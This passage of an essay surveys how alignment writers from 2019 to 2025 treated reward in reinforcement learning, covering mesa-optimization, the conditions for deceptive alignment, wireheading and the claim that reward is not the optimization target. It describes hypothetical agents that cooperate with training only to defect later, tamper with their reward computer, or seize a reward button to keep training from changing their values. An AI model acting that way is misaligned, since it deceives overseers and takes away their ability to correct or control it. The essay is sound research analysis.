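- The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates. Otherwise it has no reason to care what an update does and will simply pursue its objective now. The paper says it is unclear when training would encourage such objectives, and suggests tasks where actions have lasting consequences from one episode to the next. The return in the earlier maze covers a single episode, so it gives no direct push in that direction. Hubinger and colleagues loosen the condition in a footnote to another version of the text, where any way of gaining more by defecting later will do.
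- The agent must model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and must have some idea what that objective is. It need not know that a training algorithm exists.
- The agent must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the agent does. It could hardly discover this by trial and error, so it would need abstract reasoning or a prior belief that the pressure might not last.

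The fourth section also covers where long training would lead. The agent might internalize the base objective, remain deceptive, or reach what the paper calls corrigible alignment, in which its objective comes to "point to" its model of the base objective. Deceptive and corrigible agents use extra computation to learn what the base objective is, which is a disadvantage if training penalizes slow networks. But they can get part of the objective from their surroundings instead of storing all of it, which is an advantage if training favours short descriptions.

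The result may also depend on whether the agent learns the base objective before updates change its own objective. If it does, it can stop making the mistakes that would have led to further changes. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent changes the agent only slightly in response to any one mistake, unlike the update in the grid. They add that after an agent defects and loses score, the update might improve its planning rather than its alignment, so that it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

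The paper calls this analysis speculative, and estimates of the likelihood of deception have since diverged widely. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that it is the default outcome. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argued that it is less than 1 percent likely to emerge by default in transformative AI.

### What the deception argument needs from training

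The argument arguably requires that reward strengthens computations already present in the network. A deceptive agent works out what training rewards and does it. When the reward arrives, the update strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, including the deceptive reasoning. This is a natural way to picture the process under REINFORCE.

The paper instead argues that the agent's own objective survives because there is little pressure to change it once the agent cooperates fully with training. At that point, the agent's objective is "largely irrelevant to its outputs", so it "crystallizes", apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster networks.

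REINFORCE gives the same result. Suppose a weight affects only which distant goal the agent has, and every such goal would lead the agent to cooperate for now. Then a small change in the weight doesn't alter the action, so the derivative in the update rule is zero. The weight stays the same no matter how large the return, so reward doesn't strengthen the agent's objective.

The grid's rule replaces the objective after a wrong move and otherwise does nothing, so this example doesn't need strengthening either. A footnote adds that the threat could instead be that training never selects the agent in the first place. A version of the argument therefore works even if training accepts or rejects whole networks without adjusting them.

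It does need the weaker condition that the agent's score affects what later versions of the agent are like, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by scoring well. In the version the paper mainly addresses, training modifies an existing network, and the effect on the network's objective depends on how the network currently uses that objective. This is a substantial part of the mechanism claim, though the paper doesn't state it as a general fact about reward.

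### Sorting the passages

The selection reasoning is most explicit in a toy model from the paper's second section, which is about why networks that search might arise at all. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimization power, measured in bits, and spends $f(x)$ of it on a network that can itself apply $x$ bits of optimization to whatever situation it meets. Training divides the rest of its budget among the $N$ situations. The paper assumes that training picks the best split:

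$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, when $f(x) = x^2$, the best value is $x = N/2$ if the budget allows, so more varied environments favour networks that search more. The starting network doesn't appear in the formula. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

| Passage | What the argument turns on | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
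| Unidentifiability | How many objectives fit the training data | Selection |
| Proxies as pre-computation | Which network plans better with limited computation | Selection |
| Compression | Which network has the shorter description | Selection |
| Reachability | Whether small steps lead to a given network | Mostly update |
| Subprocess interdependence | Which change helps, given the rest of the network | Update |
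| Crystallization | Whether the objective still affects the outputs | Both |
| Race between modelling and internalization | What successive updates change first | Update |
| Update after a defection | Whether it changes the objective or the planning | Update |

Turner's objection holds for the main reasons the paper gives for expecting a proxy, but it is too strong if it means that the paper contains no reasoning about updates. The passages with such reasoning are short and hedged. They are mostly about how an update might change an objective that a network already has, and much less about how a series of rewards would build that objective from an untrained network's computations.

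The text can't show what the authors understood but didn't write down. People who know in detail how gradient descent works may still write that it "selects" a network, because this is shorter. Hubinger said on AXRP that gradient descent "selects on the internals", even while stressing that behaviour isn't all that matters. So the paper's vocabulary is weak evidence of what its authors believed, but better evidence of what a reader in 2019 could have learned from it.

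### Agents that value reward

The paper doesn't discuss wireheading or describe an agent that values the reward signal as something distinct from the task. Its robustly aligned agents come closest, if one takes the base objective to be recorded return. A corrigibly aligned agent might also qualify if it modeled the base objective as "whatever number the computer records", because its own objective would point to that model and so would be to get reward. The paper doesn't consider this case. One footnote mentions "the multi-episode return it is optimizing", but in context this means return as measured by the agent's own objective, such as the number of visits to corner B.

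In their survey of related work, Hubinger and colleagues also cite research on networks that, according to the researchers who trained them, carry out their own reinforcement learning procedure. Such a network would be an obvious candidate for valuing reward. The survey describes this research as the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but it doesn't discuss what objectives the networks had.

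One can still extend the paper's arguments to an agent that values reward. "Recorded reward" is one of many objectives that fit the training data, and the argument from unidentifiability gives no more reason to expect it than any of the others. An agent that valued reward would also have to work out what produces it, whereas a good proxy would spare it that work. Both points favour the claim that such an agent is improbable. The point about description length counts against that claim, since "whatever the computer records" may be a very short description of a complicated objective for an agent that already knows about the computer.

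## Restatements about reward between 2019 and 2021

The 2019 paper does not explicitly state what its framework implies about reward. *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik's essay of the same year, states near the start that, in general, the policy of a reinforcement learning agent is not optimising for its reward. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely to mean the goal a system pursues, so the title asserts that this goal and the reward are different things. A reader who nominated the essay in a later review of posts from 2019 called this "probably the most important core point" of the 2019 paper.

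Over the next two years, Ngo and Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, made related points. These texts all appeared before Turner's essay and are explicit about reward in places where the 2019 paper is not.

### The access argument

In the standard setup, reward changes the policy only between actions. Mikulik concludes from this that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to".

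The description of training is accurate for algorithms such as REINFORCE. The principle about access is much weaker, since people often pursue things they have no direct access to. Someone who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren will never see the full-grown tree, but her idea of it is enough to guide where she plants it. Similarly, the agent in the maze can pursue the exit from the first junction, before it can see it.

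A more charitable reading is that a policy can only pursue what it represents. Mikulik comes close to saying this in his next sentence, where he says the best we can hope for is that the policy represents the reward accurately. On this reading the argument is sound. The policy acts on its own representation, which may not match the reward, so we can't assume it pursues reward.

But this doesn't rule out a policy that represents reward and pursues it. An agent that has learned how engineers train such systems could represent "the number the training computer records" and pursue that, even if it never receives the number as an input. The repaired argument therefore supports the separation claim, that a policy's goal can differ from its reward. That is enough for Mikulik, whose thesis is only that policies don't *in general* optimise for reward. Without the repair, the argument would prove that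 no policy ever pursues reward, which is much stronger than even the improbability claim.

### Agents that can see their rewards

Mikulik qualifies his description of training with the word "standardly", and some designers include recent rewards in what the agent observes. Such an agent has direct access to past rewards, but not to the reward for the action it is about to take.

A commenter on the essay suggested a human analogy in which a small light in the corner of our visual field lit up whenever we did something that increased the number or fitness of our descendants. The light would help us judge which plans were promising, but we would still have to think of the plans. We might also come to want the light itself to be on, and learn only later that it was the output of a physical calculation we could tamper with.

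Observing reward isn't enough to make it the goal, because the light could remain a source of information about something else we cared about. Hiding reward also isn't enough to prevent it from becoming the goal, for the reason already given. Whether an agent observes its reward may well change the odds of that happening, because an agent that does observe it doesn't have to infer that reward exists.

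The frequency of the rewards matters too. A Go program such as AlphaGo gets a reward of zero until the game ends, so it has no moves left to choose by the time it could observe the result. Designers could avoid this by joining several games into one long episode, so that the program can observe the results of earlier games during later ones.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If the designers send this agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what, the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent observes has also been sent. An agent that concludes this has an incentive to interfere with the delivery of its reward.

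It need not even think the conclusion likely. Suppose that the agent in the maze gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that reaching the exit is what matters and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the recorded number is. Going to the exit is worth 1 on either hypothesis. Staying at the terminal for 100 steps and entering a 1 each time is worth 0 if the exit matters and 100 if the number does. Ignoring discounting, the expected values are

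$$\text{exit: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad \text{terminal: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10$$

so the agent goes to the terminal.

This is a counterexample to the principle about access, but it depends on the idealized agent treating reward as evidence about a goal and then pursuing whatever goal the evidence supports. REINFORCE does not require a network to infer a goal from its rewards, so one would need a separate argument that ordinary training produces such agents.

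### Goals without a strict optimizer

The 2019 paper restricts mesa-optimizers to systems that search using an explicit objective, which excludes the reflex policy that turns towards anything red. *Utility ≠ Reward* is less strict. Mikulik considers goal-directedness the important property of a mesa-optimizer, and finds a system that pursues its goal competently worrying even if its actions aren't strictly optimal. He reads "optimiser" mostly as a metaphor, as when someone calls a human an optimiser. More than a year later, he wrote that calling the main new term "mesa-optimisation" had been a mistake, and that he would probably have chosen "learned goal-directedness" instead, although it was a mouthful.

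This broader notion avoids the objection that humans fail the paper's definition, because a person can have goals without an explicit objective function in the brain. It also makes the separation claim apply to more systems. But there is no longer a definite test for whether a system qualifies. A policy that finds red objects through a large set of learned habits might count as goal-directed, while one with a single reflex probably wouldn't, and the essay doesn't specify where the boundary lies.

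Mikulik acknowledges that no one yet has a good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise. One could infer a system's goals from the outcomes its decisions tend to produce, or look inside the system and try to understand the algorithm it carries out. He prefers looking inside, partly because he thinks an account of how a system makes decisions explains more than a generalization about its behaviour.

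He also predicts that reward and the learned goal will diverge by default. He gives the same reasons as the 2019 paper, which are that many objectives fit the same training and that proxies are easier to pursue. This prediction is close to the improbability claim but not the same. In his maze, a policy departs from the reward when it runs to red objects instead of doors, so "reward" there means the task of reaching doors. A policy that cared only about the number in the computer would also depart from that task, so we can't infer from his prediction how often policies will come to care only about that number.

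### Reward as a lever

Mikulik imagines that someone has proved an objective safe and useful, and that engineers can use it as the reward. He argues that they would still have to solve the inner alignment problem and install that objective in the agent. He therefore treats the reward as an objective the agent ought to end up with.

Later in the essay, Mikulik proposes end-to-end alignment as an alternative to solving outer and inner alignment separately. Designers would try to set up training so that it produces a friendly goal directly, whether or not the reward expresses that goal. He is drawn to focusing on the mesa-objective and treating everything else "as merely levers that influence the outcome".

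In the maze with the corridor bonus, an agent that came to value entering the corridor would be inner-aligned, but it would be at least a partial failure of end-to-end alignment, because the designers never wanted that goal.

End-to-end alignment fits well with the type claim, that a reward function is a schedule of updates and not a statement of which outcomes are good. But Mikulik proposes it as a research direction, and says it is unclear how it would work in practice. A designer could also adopt it without accepting the type claim. They might think that reward functions do state which outcomes are good, and still train an agent with an inaccurate one because the results are better.

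*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comes closer to the type claim. Drexler questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a rational agent with a utility function. He says that safety discussions sometimes treat reward as analogous to such a function. In practice, he argues, the training mechanism is fundamentally distinct from the agents it produces. He writes that rewards are "sources of information and direction" for the learning system, but "are not sources of value for agents".

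Drexler supports this with reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. These added rewards, such as the bonus for entering a corridor, are conceptually distinct from the value of achieving the goal. A critic could reply that the original reward for reaching the exit might still represent what the designers value, with the shaping rewards as temporary aids. Reward shaping therefore shows that some rewards aren't statements of value, but it doesn't establish this for reward functions in general. Drexler makes the general claim as well, about three years before Turner. He doesn't explain how reward changes the computations inside a network, so his remarks state the type claim more fully than the mechanism claim.

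### A leaky abstraction

Ngo asks whether designers could make an AI safe by finding the right reward function. He first describes the usual division into outer and inner alignment, then warns against relying on it too heavily. He considers the reward function a leaky abstraction, a programmers' term for a simplified description that works only until the details it leaves out start to matter. He gives three reasons.

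One concerns tampering. A reward function runs on a computer in the same world as the agent, although the formalism places it outside the environment, where the agent can't touch it. In the limit, the best policy for obtaining reward is therefore to take control of that computer. In the maze, an agent that leaves by the exit gets at most 1, whereas one that uses the terminal can enter any number the machine accepts. Tampering would also get the most reward if the designers rewarded speed or tidiness instead, so asking which policy gets the most reward does little to help them choose a reward function.

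An agent receives rewards in only a tiny fraction of the states that the reward function covers. If each square of a ten-by-ten maze can be open or blocked, there are $2^{100}$ layouts, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A million training mazes would cover less than one in $10^{24}$ of them.

Two reward functions can give the same rewards everywhere an agent goes in training and different rewards everywhere else. Suppose an algorithm like REINFORCE trains two copies of a network, one on each function, with the same initial weights and the same random choices. The copies take the same actions in the first episode and receive the same rewards, so the algorithm changes their weights in the same way. Their next actions are then the same too, and so on to the end of training. The two trained networks are identical, even though their reward functions may disagree about almost every possible maze.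 If the network has a goal, the reward function can't by itself define it, because the part of the function that training never sampled had no effect on the network.

Ngo's remaining reason is that designers already reshape reward functions to help agents learn, usually not because they have changed their minds about what they want. Drexler made much the same observation, and Ngo uses it against the idea that one could infer an agent's goal from its reward function.

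He concludes that the objective function is probably designers' most powerful tool, but only one of several, along with the choice of network, training environment and learning algorithm. It is powerful because samples drawn from it shape the agent's motivations and thinking, but it doesn't define those motivations. He therefore thinks designers should worry less about what would happen at the extreme optimum of a reward function, which training will never reach, and more about the kind of thinking that the whole training setup encourages. Training also determines the agent's attitude to the objective function itself.

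This combines the separation claim, most of the type claim, and the part of the mechanism claim about reward acting only through training. But Ngo still describes this influence largely as selection pressure and doesn't trace how a particular reward changes a particular network.

In a footnote, Ngo calls it a mistake to think of reinforcement learning agents solely as reward-maximisers. Ngo compares this to the mistake of behaviourist psychologists, who studied how animals learn to behave in ways that increase reward but neglected the innate aspects of animal cognition. By writing "solely", Ngo leaves open the possibility that an agent wants reward among other things.

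Another footnote describes how the agent might come to do so, using a distinction from communication theory between a message, the code that expresses it and the channel that carries it. In reinforcement learning, the message is the designers' goal, such as getting out of the maze. The code is the rule that higher numbers mean better states, and the channel is the circuitry that carries the numbers to the agent. The agent might learn to care about the channel, although people usually assume that it learns some version of the message, perhaps a distorted one.

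Ngo uses pain as an example. Nerves signal that something is damaging the body, and more pain generally means more damage. People still try to avoid an electric shock they know is harmless, even though the pain no longer indicates damage. Similarly, an agent might want to keep receiving high rewards after they have stopped indicating anything about the task. The comparison works best for agents that receive their reward, as animals feel pain, which the standard policy in Mikulik's essay does not. Ngo doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is, so he can't be credited with the improbability claim.

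### A planner whose desires change

The argument with two identical networks fails for a planner that can look up the true reward of any situation it imagines, since the unsampled part of the reward function would then affect its choices. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, posted on 14 July 2021, discusses planners but rules out this ability. His agent learns a model of the world and a model of the rewards it can expect, and chooses actions it predicts will lead to high reward. It can learn about the true reward function only by receiving rewards. Engineers write the planning procedure themselves, as in the design with a trained reward predictor that Hubinger and colleagues discussed.

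Byrnes argues that a planner of this kind generally has a goal, but that the goal is generally not to maximize the reward signal. It uses learned predictions to judge how desirable things in its model of the world are. If it predicts high reward from eating candy, it plans to get candy, and it can do so without any concept of a reward signal.

Byrnes explains the role of reward by describing the system as an agent with desires and a little demon, the learning rule, that edits them. (Yudkowsky uses "daemon" in nearly the opposite sense, for the thing that optimization produces.) Suppose the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire, but the situation brings a reward of −5. The learning rule then changes the agent's desires to reduce the discrepancy. It does this crudely, for example by adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, because it has no understanding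 of the world or of what the desires mean.

Byrnes says that the agent and the demon together make up a reward-maximizing system, while the agent alone is driven by its desires. The textbook uses "agent" for the learner and the decision maker together, which is confusing because a statement that is true of the whole system can be false of the part that makes plans. Byrnes's distinction clears up much of this confusion.

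### When would a planner want reward?

The agent's model of the world may come to include the reward signal, which the agent can then desire. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward, other things equal, from a strong one, which is caring about nothing else. If reward means feeling good, which he isn't sure it does, he thinks almost all humans have at most the weak drive. He expects his learning rule to have a similar result. The agent will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, so the signal will get some of the credit, but food, friendship and other things will get credit too.

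Byrnes gives several factors that affect how strong the drive will be. If the learning rule mainly credits what the agent was thinking about slightly before the unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes a little too late to get much credit. The rule may also favour predictors that are simple functions of what the agent senses, although he says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. In an agent that can see its reward, such a bias might well favour the reward signal.

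The consideration he calls "Finders Keepers" bears most directly on the mechanism claim. The learning rule makes changes only when a reward differs from the prediction, so once one idea predicts a reward accurately, another idea that would predict it equally well gets no credit. Psychologists call this effect "blocking" when they observe it in animals.

A small calculation shows how it works. Let $w_c$ be the desirability of candy and $w_s$ that of the reward signal, both starting at 0. The agent's prediction is the sum of the values for whichever of these ideas are active, and after each reward $r$ the value of every active idea changes by

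$$\Delta w = 0.5\,(r - \text{prediction})$$

Eating candy always brings a reward of 10. If the agent has no concept of a reward signal, $w_c$ rises to 5 after the first candy, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, and it approaches 10. If the agent then learns that candy works through a reward signal, and thinks of both whenever it eats candy, its prediction is already correct, so the error is zero and $w_s$ stays at zero.

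| When the agent starts thinking of the reward signal | Final $w_c$ | Final $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first candy | 5 | 5 |
| After the second candy | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| After $w_c$ has reached 10 | 10 | 0 |

In all three rows, the agent eats candy under the same rewards and learning rule. The resulting desires differ because the agent is thinking different things when the update happens. The equations of the 2019 paper omit this part of the mechanism claim, and Byrnes states it more clearly than Mikulik or Ngo does.

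The protection against wireheading has limits. Suppose the agent in the last row accidentally gets a reward of 10 from the terminal, without any candy, while thinking about the reward signal. Its prediction is 0, so the error is 10 and $w_s$ jumps to 5. An agent that has never tried the terminal may have no desire to use it, but a single accidental success could create one. Byrnes suggests extra precautions, such as finding the reward signal in the agent's model of the world and fixing its desirability at neutral. He doesn't recommend giving a robot's supervisor a literal reward button, but he says the robot might or might not want to grab it.

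Byrnes makes the separation claim and much of the mechanism claim. His expectation of a weak drive is a guarded version of the improbability claim, since it allows an agent to value reward a little. He doesn't make the type claim. In his account, the learning rule keeps pushing the agent's desires toward agreement with reward, so reward remains the standard that the desires are supposed to meet.

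All of this concerns agents with built-in planning, which Byrnes contrasts with model-free reinforcement learning, where designers don't build in planning but a network may develop it. He calls the point that a model-free agent's goal might not match its reward "a very familiar story on this forum", refers to dozens of posts on mesa-optimization, and credits Mikulik with the slogan. This is good evidence that regular readers knew the separation claim a year before Turner's essay. Byrnes also complains that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learning agents made plans to maximize future reward, so evidently people could know the claim and still not apply it.

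### Which reward do humans pursue?

Mikulik and Byrnes both use humans as an example, but they mean different rewards. For Mikulik, the training process is evolution and the criterion is replication. Byrnes mainly considers learning within a person's lifetime, where the brain calculates the rewards. A rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain is clearly not pursuing replication, but it may be pursuing something close to the reward that its brain learns from. The same rat can therefore serve as an example for or against the idea that trained systems pursue reward, depending on which reward is meant.

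*Two notions of a goal*, an essay from December 2025, argues that evolution is an unhelpful illustration of how people acquire their motivations. With few exceptions, such as suckling, humans aren't born aiming at particular states of the world and have to learn such aims from feedback. The essay also points out that an agent whose training has stopped only chooses actions, whereas humans choose actions and learn from the results at the same time. Mikulik's argument is easiest to follow for an agent whose training has stopped. If an agent never stops learning, the reward for one action can affect its goals before it chooses the next action, even if it never observes the reward directly.

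Byrnes's account of the brain further complicates the notion of reward. He suggests that when a person thinks of eating a salty cracker, learned parts of the brain predict that the plan will result in eating salt. The brainstem, which gets information about the body's needs directly, then rewards the thought if the body is low on salt. This reward depends partly on the person's own beliefs and arrives before the person eats the cracker, so it is hard to interpret as an evaluation of an outcome. This fits the type claim fairly well, although Byrnes doesn't draw that conclusion.

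He also expects desires formed this way to be somewhat incoherent. A plan may seem attractive when the agent thinks of it one way and unattractive when it thinks of it another way, because the learning rule adjusts separate parts of a complicated model. The second equation of the 2019 paper, by contrast, gives a mesa-optimizer a single objective.

### The comment by Wei Dai

Turner later said that he hadn't found an earlier explanation of how reward builds up computations in a network. He allowed for one exception, a comment by Wei Dai "from a few years back", which he mentioned from memory without a link.

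It isn't clear which comment Turner meant. A discussion under Mikulik's essay is on a related topic, but it would be a poor precedent. One participant objected to the title because "utility" and "reward" already distinguished two kinds of agent. In Mikulik's paraphrase, a utility-maximising agent has an internal representation of a goal, while a reward-maximising agent has something more like a pointer to the external reward signal. Another participant then made a table of examples that listed a "dumb" agent trained by reinforcement learning as a reward maximiser. Turner's essay would dispute that description of simple trained agents.

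## What the 2022 essay on reward claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat the pizza and get no reward. A trained agent can therefore collect a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer.

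In the maze, the designers could test for this by disconnecting the reward from the exit and leaving the terminal in the corner working. A reward optimizer would go to the terminal. In ordinary training, reaching the exit brings the reward, so the agent doesn't face this choice, and the designers can't tell from a perfect training record which kind of agent they have.

Turner adds that an agent can meet the definition without representing reward or searching for ways to get it. A policy with only a reflex to press the terminal's keys would count, although Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't call it a mesa-optimizer. The definition also covers agents that want reward only as a means. The deceptive agent in the 2019 paper scores well so that training won't change its goal, and it might well take reward without doing the task for the same reason. It would then be a reward optimizer by Turner's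 definition, even though its goal is corner B.

### Two senses of the title

Turner means two things when he says that reward is not the optimization target. One is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (where the policy is a large neural network) "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". This is the improbability claim without the word "probably", which Turner includes in the heading of the passage defending it. The word "intrinsically" excludes the deceptive agent, so the prediction could be true even if many agents met his definition of a reward optimizer.

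The other sense is the type claim. Turner thinks most practitioners treat a reward function, like a utility function, as a measure of how good various outcomes are. On that view, a reward for putting trash away represents how good it is for the trash to be put away. Turner sees the reward as a means of building a network, because it strengthens the parts that recognize trash, go after it and put it in the can. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's cognition. In a footnote, he names reward shaping as the most prominent case that doesn't fit the practitioners' view. Drexler and Ngo had both already used reward shaping to make a similar point.

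Turner's essay exists in two versions, which word the type claim differently. In the forum version, he concludes that reward "is therefore not an optimization target at all". That is hard to reconcile with REINFORCE, for which expected return is a target in the ordinary sense. On his own website, he concludes instead that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI". This is much easier to defend, but it is close to the separation claim, which Mikulik had already made. What remains of the type claim is the statement, found in both versions, that reward does not express relative goodness.

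Turner later decided that he should have listed one more claim. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, an essay of December 2025, he writes that he had argued throughout the earlier essay that the definition of reward does not make it the optimization target. Someone could accept this and still expect every agent to pursue reward, if they had evidence for it.

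### Pizza, trash and credit assignment

Turner supports his prediction with a story about credit assignment. Someone goes for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite, and the taste releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. Turner suggests these might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the thought that the shop is nearby, and a habit of raising a slice to the mouth when hungry. None of these is about reward, so the update makes the person keener on friends and pizza shops but not on reward.

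Turner then supposes that the person eats the same pizza while thinking about how rewarding it would be. Credit assignment would correctly give that thought some of the credit too, and after enough meals the person would act for the sake of reward. Even then, Turner notes, the person would also have been thinking about the shop, so those thoughts would get some of the credit. A year earlier, Byrnes had described how credit assignment depends on the agent's current thoughts in agents with built-in planning.

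Turner then applies the story to a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. He suggests calling what the button delivers a "cognition-updater", because the everyday word "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so the updates strengthen routines such as grabbing whatever looks like trash in the middle of the camera image. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could now seize the button, but nothing in its training has led it to act for the sake of updates, and Turner sees no reason it would start.

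This argument depends on a guess about what the network was computing during training. Turner admits that he is describing gradient updates in English and that people may not have words for the concepts a network uses. He also imagines a critic asking why an agent wouldn't think about reward from the start. He replies that if the robot works in a blue room, one could equally ask why it wouldn't put trash away to make the wall blue.

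The comparison is fair for a network that begins with no concept of either, but much less fair for a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not tried to analyse this case. In the December 2025 essay he no longer endorses the argument, because such models already have a concept of reward, and training could strengthen thoughts that involve it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

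Turner has also corrected his account of the update. He originally wrote that reward reinforces antecedent computations, the ones that ran before the reward and led to it. On 15 November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

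The difference matters because an update can strengthen a connection that played no part in the action. Suppose a network detects a red light on the wall but ignores it because the weight from the detector to the action is zero. The derivative for that weight can still be nonzero. If the light was on when the agent did something that brought reward, the update may change the weight so that the light affects the agent's later actions.

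This weakens the argument about the trash robot. A robot that represents the button's signal without acting on it might begin to act on it after an ordinary update. Turner allows for something like this in the pizza passage, where credit assignment might connect a prediction of reward to a motor routine, but he treats it as only one possible direction. *Reward is not the optimization target* also still contains some of the old wording, including the statement that "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it".

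### Selection for whatever comes with reward

Turner argues that one can't in general infer that selecting for something yields an agent that optimizes it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, for example, and did not produce animals that pursue it. A critic might make this inference about reward, ignoring what the agent is thinking and arguing that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner acknowledges that the inference might still hold for reinforcement learning, but it needs further support.

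He also replies, more specifically, that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object. An agent that wants reward then scores no better than one that wants to reach the goal or one that wants red things. The red-door maze example uses the same reasoning, but here recorded reward is also one of the objectives that fit.

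The reply works only when the match is exact. Suppose people grade 1,000 tasks, and on 20 of them they mistakenly reward a wrong answer that looks right and give nothing for the correct one. An agent that always does the task gets 980 rewards, while one that works out what the graders will reward gets 1,000. Training therefore favours the second agent by about 2 percent. That agent might want recorded reward, or it might want only the graders' approval. Turner's point still holds, but the objectives that still earn equal reward are much closer to reward than "put the trash away" is.

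### Why the convergence theorems don't settle it

Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest return. If they applied to real agents, an agent's thoughts during training would not affect its final policy.

Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 immediately or walk fifty steps to a drug with a reward of 1,000, and that the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. After one sweep through the table, the high value has reached the state next to the drug. After fifty sweeps it has reached the agent's own state, where the drug is worth

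$$0.9^{49} \times 1000 \approx 5.7$$

This is more than 1, so the agent sets off. In Turner's version, it crosses the world for cocaine. He argues that if the theorems described people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become an addict.

Turner thinks the theorems don't describe people or any other real agent, because their guarantees apply only after an agent that learns by trial and error has tried every action in every state, typically many times. An AI that tried everything even once would quickly destroy itself. He infers that real agents won't explore in this way, that they won't explore wireheading either, and that the theorems therefore don't apply "even in spirit".

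He is surely right that the guarantee fails. But a missing guarantee isn't evidence that the agent will end up wanting something other than reward, and an agent can learn where reward comes from without exploring. Value iteration calculates from a description of the environment, so the agent in the example can plan a route to the drug without trying it first. A capable agent might likewise read about the terminal in the maze and plan a route to it. Whether it would want to depends on its goals.

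### Leaving the button alone

Turner argues that an agent's existing goals would give it a reason not to wirehead. A robot that cares about putting trash away, and understands its own training, can foresee that pressing the reward button would strengthen its tendency to press it. The robot would then come to care about the button and put less trash away, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning works for most other goals, and Turner thinks it explains why people who care about, say, dogs don't usually try to stimulate their own reward circuitry.

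Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. Pope calls this seeking power rather than reward, though either motive could lead the robot to take the button from people.

Hubinger and colleagues had also described a deceptive agent that protects its goal from updates, but theirs does so by collecting reward, because in their example a low score triggers the change. An agent that wants to keep its goal may therefore seek or avoid reward, depending on which updates it expects to follow. In both arguments, the agent has to care about what happens after the next update and know how training works.

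Early in training an agent lacks this foresight. If it hits the button by accident, credit assignment will make it more likely to hit it again. Turner recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. The advice is sensible, but it implies that an agent with early access could go wrong.

A medical case that Turner cites elsewhere also counts against the argument. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a December 2022 essay, he quotes an account of a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and found the stimulation erotic. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used for the controls. Turner concludes that it's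 good that people aren't aligned with their reward circuitry. But this woman presumably cared about her family before the operation, and that didn't protect her. The account is a magazine's summary of a 1986 journal article about one patient, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

### Exceptions and scope

Turner allows that reward optimizers are possible. His clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward function were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it becomes more intelligent.

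Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to place a small, secondary value on reward, and he thinks some humans value it strongly. In a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He uses the same example to define a reward optimizer, which would make that choice if pleasure were reward. But he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals and doesn't think they are the same.

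Broad training could be another exception. Solving mazes and writing sonnets take different skills, but a habit of thinking about reward might help an agent with both and so get credit from both. Turner raises this possibility and answers that training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, which repeats his reply about selection. That doesn't address the point about credit. The comparison with blue walls also fails here, because the agent doesn't meet a blue wall in every task.

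A note Turner added in September 2023 limits the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting" and names REINFORCE and PPO, the latter of which developers have often used to train chatbots. The body of the essay still gives his opinion that the main lessons apply more generally, and that the type claim should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

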